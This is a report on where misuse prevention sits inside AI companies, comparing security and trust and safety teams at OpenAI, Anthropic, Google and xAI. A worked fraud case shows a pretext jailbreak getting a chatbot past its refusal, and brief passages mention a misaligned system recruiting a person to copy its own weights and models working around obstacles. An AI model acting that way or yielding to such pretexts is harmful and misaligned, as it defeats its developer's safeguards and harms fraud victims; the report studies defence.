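# Where misuse prevention should sit inside AI companies: security, trust and safety, or a team of its own

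## What misuse prevention involves, and the two professions that claim it

Misuse prevention is the work an AI developer does to stop people from using its models to cause harm. Staff write rules for customers, build safeguards (technical or procedural barriers such as automatic filters, identity checks and account bans), detect and investigate violations, and act on what they find. Companies needed most of these skills before chatbots existed, and two professions supply them. Security teams protect a company's systems, data and people from attackers. Trust and safety teams write and enforce the rules on how a product's users may behave. Both have a plausible claim to misuse prevention, and AI developers have to decide whether to give it to one of them or to a separate team.

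### What counts as misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Companies also use the word for breaches of their usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with their models, whether or not anyone is harmed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft voluntary guidelines, gives serious examples: help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, sexual images of children, and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

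Harm that a model causes by acting on its own is a separate problem. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system causes harm without knowing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly separates malicious use from malfunctions, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

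Model theft is a different problem, because a thief who copies the weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model, can run it without any of the company's filters or monitoring. Shah and colleagues therefore distinguish security measures, which stop people from stealing a model, from deployment measures, which stop people from getting dangerous help through the ordinary interface. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also lists protection from unauthorised access and the monitoring of misuse as separate objectives. An attack on the company, such as a break-in to its customer database, need not involve the model at all.

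These categories overlap in practice. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would be misalignment, misuse and theft in one incident.

### Security teams

*An Introduction to Information Security* (Nieles, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2017), a guide from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines information security as protecting information and systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, in order to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed it, and availability means that people who need it can get it promptly and reliably. An AI developer loses confidentiality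 if an outsider reads customers' conversations, integrity if someone tampers with its training data, and availability if a flood of junk traffic takes the service down.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 divides a security programme into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Detection consists of continuous monitoring and the analysis of adverse events, while response includes managing, analysing and reporting an incident and limiting the damage. In a large company, security operations staff do the monitoring, and their performance is often measured by time to detect, the interval between the start of hostile activity and its discovery. Incident responders take over once an attack is under way, and afterwards they write a post-incident review of what went wrong and what will change. Threat intelligence analysts study who is behind hostile activity, how they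 work and what they may do next.

The chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for all of this, but does not usually make the final decision on how much risk the company should run. Nieles and colleagues leave that decision to management, which has to weigh each protection against its cost and the trouble it causes the system's users.

### Trust and safety teams

Alex Stamos, who ran security at Yahoo and then at Facebook, expected to spend most of his time in those jobs on traditional security problems. He found that most of the harm people suffer online involves no break-in or clever technical trick. *Fighting the Forever War*, a textbook he has since drafted with Grossman and Pfefferkorn, defines trust and safety as preventing the "technically correct use" of a product to cause harm. A hacker who manipulates a database into releasing private information has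 created a security problem, while someone who sends an abusive message has created a trust and safety problem, because the system stored the message and showed it to the victim just as its engineers intended.

The name "trust and safety" comes from online commerce. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) guide *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, the term emerged between 1999 and 2010, and eBay was an early adopter. "Trust" meant trust among eBay's users and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping those users safe. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, argues that eBay built central control under corporate pressure as it outgrew its startup years, and that the rise of such control ended an earlier hope that online communities would govern themselves. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* traces Google's trust and safety work to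 people who gamed its search rankings, Facebook's to pornography and other unwanted posts, and Amazon's to fraudulent listings. According to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, the function grew out of the legal department in some companies because new laws on copyright and illegal content gave them a reason to set it up.

For most of its history, trust and safety responded to harm after it happened, by removing posts that users had flagged. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), a workshop study with 43 experts, describes a shift towards designing products that make harm harder to do. It also distinguishes trust and safety from "responsible AI", which means making the model itself safer through its training data and later adjustments. Research staff usually do that work, which gives them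 some claim to misuse prevention as well.

A trust and safety team normally contains people who write policy, people who run daily enforcement (operations), investigators and engineers. Data scientists estimate prevalence, the share of all activity that violates the rules, from a random sample. Companies arrange these people in several ways, which TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* sets out:

- In a centralised model, one team under one leader owns the rules and their enforcement for the whole company. Users get consistent treatment and somebody is clearly accountable. The danger is that product teams come to see the central team as a cost and an obstacle, and stop inviting it to discussions of new services.
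- In a dispersed or embedded model, specialists sit inside each business unit and answer to its head. They can shape a product while colleagues are still designing it. However, two units may rule differently on the same behaviour, and a specialist whose boss cares only about growth has a reason to keep quiet.
- Mixed models combine the two, mostly in companies that run several very large services.

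Most large technology companies have chosen the centralised model, and they divide the central team by job, product or type of abuse. TSPA bases its account of the trade-offs on reasoning rather than comparisons of companies, so it is best read as practitioners' experience. According to TSPA, central teams most often report up to the chief executive, the chief operating officer or the general counsel, a list that does not include the CISO. An AI developer that put misuse prevention under its CISO would depart from what platforms usually do with their nearest equivalent.

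### One case, from the rule to the repair

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot, and a customer asks it for text messages that pretend to come from a bank's fraud department, then for a copy of the bank's login page. The chatbot refuses to make the page until the customer says he teaches a fraud-awareness course for bank staff. He then pastes in a retired man's name, address and savings balance, and asks for a telephone script that will persuade the man to hand his bank card to a courier the next morning.

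The company's response began months earlier, when somebody wrote the rule. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles*, which describes platforms rather than AI developers, assigns this task to content policy staff. The rule has to forbid posing as a bank to get money but still allow real fraud-awareness courses. The request is dual use, meaning the same words can serve a legitimate end or a harmful one. Security teams also write policies, but theirs mostly cover the company's own employees and systems.

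A classifier, a program that labels requests or outputs as likely violations, now flags the account. On platforms, trust and safety engineers build such programs, and TSPA includes security engineers among the people who do so. Security teams run similar software that flags odd logins or network traffic. At an AI developer, the model's own researchers may have to help, because one method that Shah and colleagues describe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Some of the platforms' tools also work less well at an AI developer. Platforms catch known images of child abuse by matching uploads against a database, but a newly generated image has no entry to match, as Stamos (2026) points out to his students in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*.

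Next, a person reads the conversation. This is operations work, which some platforms give to outside contractors. The reviewer judges whether the customer really teaches a course. If he does, the flag was a false positive, meaning that the classifier mistakenly flagged legitimate activity as a violation. Security analysts review alerts in much the same way, though they more often study logs and files than what someone meant.

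The retired man's address settles the matter for the reviewer, who passes the case to an investigator. The investigator finds four more accounts with the same payment card and the same messages. One belongs to a small accounting firm whose password was stolen. The two professions are hardest to tell apart in investigation. Trust and safety teams have their own staff for tracing networks of abusers, and TSPA lists "threat intelligence investigator" as one of their usual job titles, which would suit a security team equally well.

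Facebook's inquiry into the 2016 US election shows the same overlap. Stamos's team found hundreds of fake accounts and about $100,000 of advertising by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. The people running the accounts posed as Americans, formed groups and bought advertisements, using features that Facebook offers everyone. They did not hack Facebook, although hackers played a part in the wider campaign. A team under the chief security officer investigated the accounts, but Stamos and colleagues class the offence as a trust and safety matter.

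The company then bans the customer's account and three of the linked ones, and locks the accounting firm's account until the firm has a new password. Such steps are called enforcement, which also includes refusals, warnings, restrictions and reports to the authorities. Trust and safety operations would traditionally handle the bans, while security's incident responders would deal with the stolen password.

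Somebody must also decide whether to refer the case to the police before the courier arrives in the morning. Platforms have law enforcement response teams, but these mainly assess requests from the police. According to TSPA, they also work with outside agencies to help people in crisis. They and the lawyers would probably handle a referral. Reporting child abuse material is routine, and Kelley and colleagues put the number of reports to the US clearing house at more than 20 million in 2024. A planned fraud against one man calls for individual judgement. Security teams report incidents too, but Nieles and colleagues describe the incident response team's duty as preventing damage to the organisation, its personnel and other organisations, which does not cover the retired man. Their guide is for organisations that protect their own systems, so the omission reflects the profession's usual focus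 and does not forbid a security team from calling the police.

Finally, the company changes its safeguards. The security habit of writing a post-incident review fits well here. Policy staff may tighten the rule, engineers may retrain the classifier, or researchers may train the chatbot so that the story about a course no longer works. Changes can also loosen safeguards. Stamos (2026) notes in *AI Safety Part I* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both relaxed restrictions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics after finding that the restrictions blocked legitimate work.

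### Why the question is hard

Going by job descriptions alone, trust and safety could claim nearly every step of this case except the stolen password, which would go to security, and the retraining, which would go to researchers. But the case began with a rule about users, which tends to make it look like rule enforcement. The accounting firm would describe it as a break-in, and the retired man, who has never used the chatbot or agreed to its terms, would describe it as a crime that a company saw coming.

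The test of "technically correct use" does not separate these versions, because AI models make the line between correct use and hacking less clear. The customer's story about his course was a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past a model's safeguards. He typed ordinary sentences into the system, much as the Russian operators used Facebook the way anyone could. Yet he also made it do something its engineers had trained it to refuse. Stamos and colleagues describe hacking similarly, as getting past a system's controls so that it performs in a way its engineers did not intend. Stamos's own lecture slides put jailbreaks under AI security and misuse under trust and safety. Under that scheme, different messages in the same conversation belong to different departments.

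Each profession also needs the other's knowledge. *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0* (McDaniel and Koushanfar, 2023), a research agenda for the US National Science Foundation, presents trust and safety as an expansion of computer security from protecting technology to protecting people. The agenda notes that trust and safety depends on sound security, since a data breach can do people immense harm. It also lists places where standard security tools fail against abuse. For instance, a login check does little against a violent partner who knows the password and connects from the same house.

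How a company describes the event affects what its staff do first. A threat intelligence analyst may want to leave the linked accounts open for a few days to learn who runs them. An enforcement team will want to close them at once, as it would for anyone else who broke the rule. The retired man needs somebody to warn him before the courier arrives.

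## How AI developers organise the work now

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI organise misuse prevention differently. OpenAI splits its investigations between its security department and a department that handles abuse of its products. Anthropic keeps almost all of the work in one organisation, Safeguards. Google divides it among a trust and safety team, a threat intelligence group and its AI laboratory. At xAI, an operations team enforces the rules on both the company's chatbot, Grok, and the social network X.

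Much of the evidence comes from job advertisements. These are good evidence of a team's existence, its intended work and the colleagues its members will work with, but weaker evidence of who makes the decisions. An investigator whose duties include "disrupting" abuse might be able to ban an account immediately or might first need approval from a manager and a lawyer, and the advertisement would probably read the same either way. Many advertisements are also undated, so a team may have moved to another part of the company since they were written.

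### OpenAI's two investigating teams

OpenAI's Threat Intelligence team is part of the Security department. According to an undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, the team tries to identify people who try to break into the company's systems and people who misuse its models. The advertised job focuses on misuse "in support of cyber operations", which means hacking and preparing for it.

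OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team handles misuse of the company's products more generally. *Abuse Investigator* (2026), a job advertisement from March, lists the team as a separate department. Some of its investigators look for users trying to make or deliver biological or chemical weapons, according to *Abuse Investigator (CBRN)*. Others look for users who sexually exploit children. OpenAI reports apparent child abuse images and other credible threats to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house. The department also reviews child safety cases and enforces the rules in them, according to *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist*.

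OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator* gives the fullest description of the ordinary work, and the duties it lists closely resemble those of the threat investigator in Security. Both investigators search large sets of company data for signs of abuse, work out what the abuser is doing and stop it. They also write small programs to speed up the next investigation and share their findings so that colleagues can improve detection and enforcement.

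The two jobs differ more in emphasis. The threat investigator studies in depth particular attackers' infrastructure, techniques and use of AI. OpenAI expects the investigator to combine the company's own records with public information and data from outside vendors. The abuse investigator deals more with volume, and OpenAI judges success partly by how much the tools this investigator builds improve the other investigators' efficiency. The abuse investigator also joins an on-call rota for urgent cases outside working hours, and may have to look at sexual or violent material. OpenAI mentions neither condition to applicants for the security post.

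The required backgrounds differ more. For Threat Intelligence, OpenAI wants experience in threat intelligence, incident response, offensive security (attacking systems with permission, to find their weaknesses) or a closely related field. For the abuse post, it asks for at least five years of investigating and mitigating abuse, four years of technical projects, and deep expertise in at least two subjects from a long list. The list includes terrorism, fraud, violence and child exploitation. It also includes several subjects that security teams work on, such as encryption, product exploits, prompt injection (slipping instructions into material that a model reads so that it obeys the attacker) and distillation (training a model on the answers of a competitor's model). An applicant could therefore qualify for the abuse team almost entirely on security experience.

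OpenAI expects the threat investigator to work with the rest of Security and with Safety Systems, Product Policy and Integrity (a name that platforms often give to teams fighting spam and fake accounts). The abuse investigator works with engineering, legal, policy, global affairs and security. Access to lawyers and government-relations staff suits a team whose cases can end with a report to an outside authority. Although the abuse investigator's partners include security, the threat investigator's don't include Intelligence and Investigations, unless OpenAI counts it as part of Safety Systems or Integrity.

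The teams' work overlaps in several places. OpenAI wants the threat investigator to produce findings on "platform abuse" as well as on cyber operations, and platform abuse could describe most of what Intelligence and Investigations does. The abuse investigator occasionally takes a turn in an incident response role, sorting urgent threats and briefing senior leaders, which is traditionally a security job. Both departments also have threat intelligence expertise. OpenAI's *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations* lists it first among the kinds of expertise in the abuse department, ahead of quantitative analysis and geopolitics.

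The customer who wanted a fake bank login page would probably go to Intelligence and Investigations, since fraud is on its list. If he belonged to a criminal group that also used ChatGPT to write malware, either team could reasonably investigate him. OpenAI may well have an internal rule for such cases, but neither advertisement gives one.

Intelligence and Investigations also covers some harm that is not misuse. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)* looks for models that act with growing independence or find ways around obstacles, including behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI would accept a background in AI safety, security or trust and safety. The company has evidently decided that the people who examine records of user activity should also examine records of what its models did.

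Other staff decide whether a customer gets access. OpenAI's *Fraud and Risk Analyst* advertisement calls for at least five years of experience in identity verification, fraud, trust and safety or risk investigations, and for someone comfortable deciding who should be on the platform. It is one of the few advertisements that mention making a decision as part of the job. In 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive who also oversees research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. It is unclear whether that executive is also responsible for Intelligence and Investigations.

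### Anthropic's Safeguards organisation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one team, Safeguards, that handles misuse from setting the rules to responding to violations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They write the usage policy and ask outside experts in areas such as terrorism and child safety to help find its weak points. Before a model is released, they test whether it follows the policy. After release, they run classifiers on its conversations, warn or ban users, and measure how common particular harms are.

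Anthropic gives an example of what this arrangement is meant to achieve. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, staff found that spammers could use it to produce and spread more spam. Before the launch, they built new ways to detect this and added the option to disable the tool for any account that showed signs of misuse. A trust and safety team that first heard of the tool on launch day could not have done this in time. However, this is Anthropic's own example, and a company with separate teams that talked to each other might have done the same.

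Safeguards depends on other teams for fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, and has to work with them when it wants Claude to refuse something new. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes Safeguards as testing the policies and research teams as studying emerging risks, such as AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Two of those teams, the Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science, publish their own findings.

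The threat intelligence team within Safeguards investigates real cases of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* divides the team's work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they were. The team then bans the accounts, uses the case to improve classifiers and policies, and sometimes shares what it learned with governments or the public. Safeguards combines security-style investigation with the trust and safety work of banning users and revising policy.

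Anthropic tends to label this work as trust and safety. It advertised the post *Software Engineer, Safeguards* under the heading "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" and preferred engineers who had worked on spam, fraud or abuse detection. The Safeguards organisation also does traditional platform work. It reviews content that users report, and Anthropic has advertised for someone to oversee its handling of copyright complaints.

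Anthropic's Safeguards organisation also covers hacking, which OpenAI assigns at least partly to Security. *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Cyber Harms* describes a manager whose analysts and contractors deal with customers using Claude for cyberattacks or malware. When a case exposes a gap in the rules, the manager takes it to the policy designers in the same organisation. Cyber misuse is one of many categories of harm that Anthropic hires for. Axios' *Help wanted* reports that in July 2026 the company had 32 openings for people to prevent dangerous uses of its models, including posts for chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. Sorting staff by type of harm lets a company hire a nuclear specialist who has never worked in security or trust and safety.

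Two leaders of Safeguards have experience in both security and trust and safety. Jacob Klein, the head of threat intelligence, was a strategic threat intelligence manager at Google, where he designed the company's approach to violent extremism. He later built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, before joining Anthropic, according to RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Jacob Klein*. Colleen Mearn, who heads enforcement and operations, was an FBI intelligence analyst before she led trust and safety operations at the audio app Clubhouse and policy work at YouTube, according to a biography from Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy. Two careers are a small sample, but they show that people can move between the professions and lead parts of the same organisation.

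Protecting Anthropic itself is a separate job. Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* describes a team that guards the company's staff, buildings and operations. Its intelligence lead tracks political instability, terrorism, crime, activism, disloyal insiders and governments that target AI companies. That list does not include customers who misuse Claude. The lead works with Legal, Compliance, "DnR" (probably detection and response) and "SecEng" (probably security engineering).

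Anthropic has two teams that do "threat intelligence". One looks at threats to Anthropic, and the other at threats that Claude's users pose to everyone else. OpenAI's Threat Intelligence team does some of both. The difference matters when the same group of hackers uses a company's model against outside victims and also tries to break into the company. At OpenAI a single team could follow the group throughout, while at Anthropic two teams would have to share their findings.

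An Anthropic advertisement for another enforcement post gives a rare hint of how the company prepares serious cases for a decision. Enforcement staff gather evidence from intelligence, detection and human review into a file fit for "formal escalation", and assess the strength of the case with the legal and policy teams. This suggests that several people have a say in the most serious cases, but the advertisement doesn't specify who makes the final decision.

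### Google's three groups

Google had large security and trust and safety teams long before it had a chatbot, and it has given each of them part of the work of preventing misuse. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Trust and Safety is responsible for detecting misuse of the Gemini API, which lets outside software use Google's models, and of AI Studio, where developers try them out. Automated systems scan for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Manual checks follow if a project repeatedly shows suspicious activity.

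Google's Trust and Safety team also works on products before launch. *Principal Analyst, Trust and Safety Trusted Experiences, GenAI* describes a senior analyst who designs the tests for a new AI product, checks what has been done about the risks, and brings together colleagues from DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), the legal department and the product teams. Coordinating these colleagues does not necessarily include the power to overrule them.

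The Google Threat Intelligence Group studies hostile groups and how they use AI. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity in Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that helps organisations after a break-in. Mandiant adds information that a model's conversation logs cannot provide, because its staff see what attackers did to their victims, possibly with another company's model. In the same month, Google announced that the group had for the first time found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks the discovery may have prevented that.

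When the group finds someone misusing Gemini, at least two more steps follow. In one case, Google disabled the attacker's assets, and DeepMind then used the findings to strengthen the classifiers and the model so that the model would refuse similar requests. In its account of the case, Google doesn't say which team disabled the assets. It may have been Trust and Safety or the threat intelligence group itself.

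Besides repairing models, DeepMind approves new ones for release through its Launch Review forum, while products built on those models go through other reviews, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). DeepMind also has a commercial role. In August, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu would run DeepMind and report to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, so he is responsible for making the models popular as well as for repairing their weaknesses.

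Google has moved people between these groups more than once. In April 2024 it transferred the responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind, to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled", and it had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety (Google, *Building for our AI future*). The two sides still had separate heads in February 2026, when Richardson and King (2026) signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* as vice presidents for Trust and Safety at Google and for Responsibility at DeepMind. That autumn, Google moved DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people into global affairs, the division for lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team's duties had included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according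 to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, citing a Wall Street Journal report. Some of the people who test for the most severe kinds of misuse therefore now work in a different division from those who train the model.

### xAI's shared operations team

xAI, which calls itself SpaceXSI in newer advertisements, comes closest to the way a social media platform does this work. Its Safety Operations analysts enforce the terms of service on both X and Grok. The analyst in xAI's *Sr. Analyst, Safety Operations (Child Safety)* removes content, investigates difficult cases, handles users' appeals and recognises when a case needs to go to the lawyers or to the US clearing house. The same person labels examples to train Grok, which the company wants to use for enforcing its rules. xAI asks for three years in child safety, criminal investigation, trust and safety operations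 or another safety field, and it values experience at a social media company.

Sharing one team is useful when somebody makes an abusive image with Grok and posts it on X, because the same analysts can deal with both the person who made it and the post. Engineers build the automated safeguards. SpaceXSI's *Member of Technical Staff* role involves working with researchers and product staff to develop safeguards for Grok's images, video and audio, including real-time moderation.

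Advertised pay suggests that xAI and OpenAI are hiring for rather different work. xAI's *Senior Analyst* (2026), an April advertisement for a Safety Operations post in Palo Alto, offers $43.75 to $62.50 an hour, or roughly $91,000 to $130,000 a year full-time. OpenAI's advertisement for an abuse investigator in San Francisco a few weeks earlier offers $288,000 to $425,000. Both also offer shares in the company. xAI seems to want experienced people to work through a steady flow of cases, while OpenAI is paying for specialists in unusual cases. This compares only one post at each company, and xAI may pay other staff much more for investigations.

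xAI describes its structure as flat, but it has also advertised for a manager to lead the analysts, in xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*. The executive above that manager is not identified. The "IT, Operations" heading on some of the listings is a job board's category and says nothing reliable about the department.

### The four companies compared

The companies differ most over which team handles hacking. OpenAI assigns it at least partly to Security, Anthropic assigns it to Safeguards, and Google has a threat intelligence group that studies it, in addition to the Trust and Safety staff who monitor Gemini. The companies agree much more about child exploitation, which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all handle outside a security department, in teams that also deal with other breaches of the rules.

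The table lists the department each team belongs to, where known. A team listed as its own department may still report to an executive in research, product or security.

| Company | Team | Parent department | Harms covered | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Threat Intelligence | Security | Attacks on the company; use of its models for hacking | Undated |
| OpenAI | Intelligence and Investigations | Its own department; executive above it unclear | Fraud, terrorism, violence, child exploitation, biological and chemical threats; also risky behaviour by models | March 2026 for the department; duties undated |
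| Anthropic | Safeguards, including Threat Intelligence | Its own organisation; executive above it unclear | Breaches of the usage policy, including hacking, scams, child exploitation and weapons; also copyright | August 2025 and July 2026; some duties undated |
| Anthropic | Global Safety, Intelligence and Security | Unclear | Threats to staff, buildings and operations | Undated |
| Google | Trust and Safety | Central Google team; executive above it unclear | Hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content, other misuse of Gemini | February 2026 for its head; monitoring duties undated |
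| Google | Threat Intelligence Group | Unconfirmed; Google Cloud's website carries its reports | Hacking and other hostile activity that uses AI | May 2026 |
| Google | DeepMind | Its head answers to Google's chief executive | Repairs to models and classifiers after misuse; approval of model releases | February and August 2026; repairs undated |
| Google | AI responsibility team | Global affairs, from September 2026 | Testing for nuclear, biological and chemical risks; effects of chatbots on people | August 2026 |
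| xAI | Safety Operations | Unclear | Illegal and harmful content on X and Grok, including child exploitation | April 2026; some duties undated |

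## The case for placing misuse prevention in security

Of the four companies, only OpenAI clearly runs some of its misuse investigations from a security department. The case for doing so, and for moving the rest of the work there, starts with how serious misusers behave. When a safeguard stops them, they try something else. The customer who wanted a fake bank login page could return the next day with a new e-mail address, another person's payment card and a better story. He might ask for the page in five harmless-looking pieces from five accounts, and a reviewer who checks each conversation separately against the usage policy could pass all five.

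Security staff are used to opponents who adapt to their defences. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Nine said that government-backed attackers were the hardest to defend against. One manager called such an attacker a "moving target", because foreign groups keep buying new web domains and internet addresses to replace the blocked ones. Another described intruders who began with a phishing e-mail to a researcher's secretary and later broke into the mail server, where they could watch the defenders' response. An analyst said the job requires an "adversarial mindset". OpenAI likewise expects its threat investigators to "think like an adversary" and anticipate how people will misuse its models.

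Security also already runs an emergency service. In a typical operations centre, junior analysts sort alerts in real time and pass the harder ones to senior colleagues, who can block the activity or disable an account. In a study by Kokulu and colleagues, one manager said the team had 30 minutes to contain the most urgent attacks and 48 hours for the least urgent, and met its deadlines 87% of the time. The retired man, who expects a courier in the morning, needs a similarly fast response. An AI developer could build the same service outside security, and OpenAI's abuse investigators already take turns on call. But a small company may struggle to staff two rotas.

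Someone banned by one AI developer can open an account with another within minutes, so developers benefit from sharing what they know. Security teams have long exchanged information about attackers through commercial and free feeds and through professional bodies. In one interview study, 11 of the 18 interviewees found this information useful, while five complained of large volumes of irrelevant material. One manager's collection had grown from 17 to 20 terabytes in two months, and the team was trying to filter out half. These exchanges would help an AI developer most against groups with servers, domains and malicious software to trace, and much less against a person typing ordinary sentences on a home connection.

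### Facebook's wider definition of security

Facebook's security team took on this less technical kind of abuse before chatbots became popular. Weedon, Nuland and Stamos (2017) wrote in *Information Operations and Facebook* that the company had expanded its security focus from hacking, malware, spam and scams to "more subtle and insidious forms of misuse". They mainly meant information operations, which are organised attempts by governments or other groups to distort political opinion. Weedon managed Facebook's threat intelligence team and Nuland was an analyst on it. Both had done similar work at companies that track hackers.

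Weedon and colleagues described three parts of an operation: stealing private information, creating content, and using fake accounts to spread it. During the 2016 US election, attackers stole data from systems outside Facebook, set up websites to publish it, and created fake personas to draw attention to it. A separate group used fake accounts to push related themes. Facebook found no sign that any accounts on its platform had been hacked, so a security team that dealt only with attacks on the company's own systems could have treated the operation as outside its responsibilities.

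The team identified fake accounts by their behaviour, such as publishing the same material repeatedly or suddenly posting far more than usual, and ignored the content of their posts. By mid-April 2017, Facebook had used improved methods of this kind to act against more than 30,000 fake accounts in France. The security team therefore did not have to decide whether a political opinion was acceptable. The team still needed people who understood politics, because most of the fake accounts in these operations were run by people with language skills and some knowledge of the target country. The sponsors were also harder to deter than spammers, who give up when an account costs more than it earns.

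Some of this applies to AI developers. In the bank case, an investigator linked the accounts by their payment card and repeated messages, without having to judge what the messages meant. But in a chatbot conversation, the content is often the only sign of harm. For example, a single request for a phone script aimed at a named pensioner may not be unusual in its timing or volume.

Weedon and colleagues also reported that the operations' content made up less than 0.1% of the total reach of civic content on Facebook from September to December 2016. A team of engineers, analysts and data scientists produced the estimate. It covered only the accounts that Facebook had linked to information operations by then, and even such a small share could include many people.

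Facebook kept removing deceptive networks after it reorganised its security staff in 2018. Its *Threat Report* (2021) covers the networks the company removed from 2017 to 2020, whose operators included governments, commercial companies, politicians and fringe political groups.

### Verified access to hacking tools

Many requests for help with hacking are dual use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" and might want either to fix the flaws or to exploit them. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

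OpenAI and Anthropic let some customers do more than others, depending on who they are. Security departments have long controlled access to payroll records and source code in this way. They check a person's identity, grant only the permissions the job requires, protect the account from theft and keep records of its use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page tells customers to treat each approval "like any other privileged access", and to give the highest tier only to the small group whose work the lower tiers still block.

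OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers, and Anthropic's has three. Much of the work these programmes allow is penetration testing (authorised break-ins).

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations; adults with a paid account | Individuals: identity check and a physical security key. Organisations: review of their security work and plans | Fewer refusals of defensive work, on some general models |
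| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few exceptions | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls | Models specialised in hacking; fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Business or identity verification; a description of the work; basic account security | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether suspected flaws are real |
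| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of an established testing team or firm; background checks on staff | Penetration testing and developing attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers |

The difference between tiers can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test with requests for advanced hacking help, such as getting past a login check or gaining extra privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0%. One request was for a tool to get past the password store on a Mac and decrypt the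 browser's cookies, which would be as useful to a thief as to a tester. The test measures how much more approved customers can do, not how well the checks keep attackers out.

Someone could also steal an approved customer's account, so OpenAI requires individual members to sign in with a physical key instead of a password. Anthropic requires customers to replace the keys their software uses to reach Claude at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys in its lowest tier. It also keeps members' data to look for misuse, with exemptions for some organisations. Extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

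A company can reduce the risk further by giving customers the results of a model's work without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. OpenAI does give some customers access to its newest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, but even Red members need separate approval to use it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the restriction to fear that attackers could use the model to supercharge cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company has also trained the model to stay within the limits that its users set, so the safeguards depend on research staff as well as on access checks.

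These programmes leave out some legitimate users. Independent researchers, however skilled, can normally reach only the lowest tier at either company. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two testers with suitable certificates. In an October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic added that it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. It also added that it considered whether somebody could force an applicant to hand over its access, a test that an honest company can fail because of the country it operates in.

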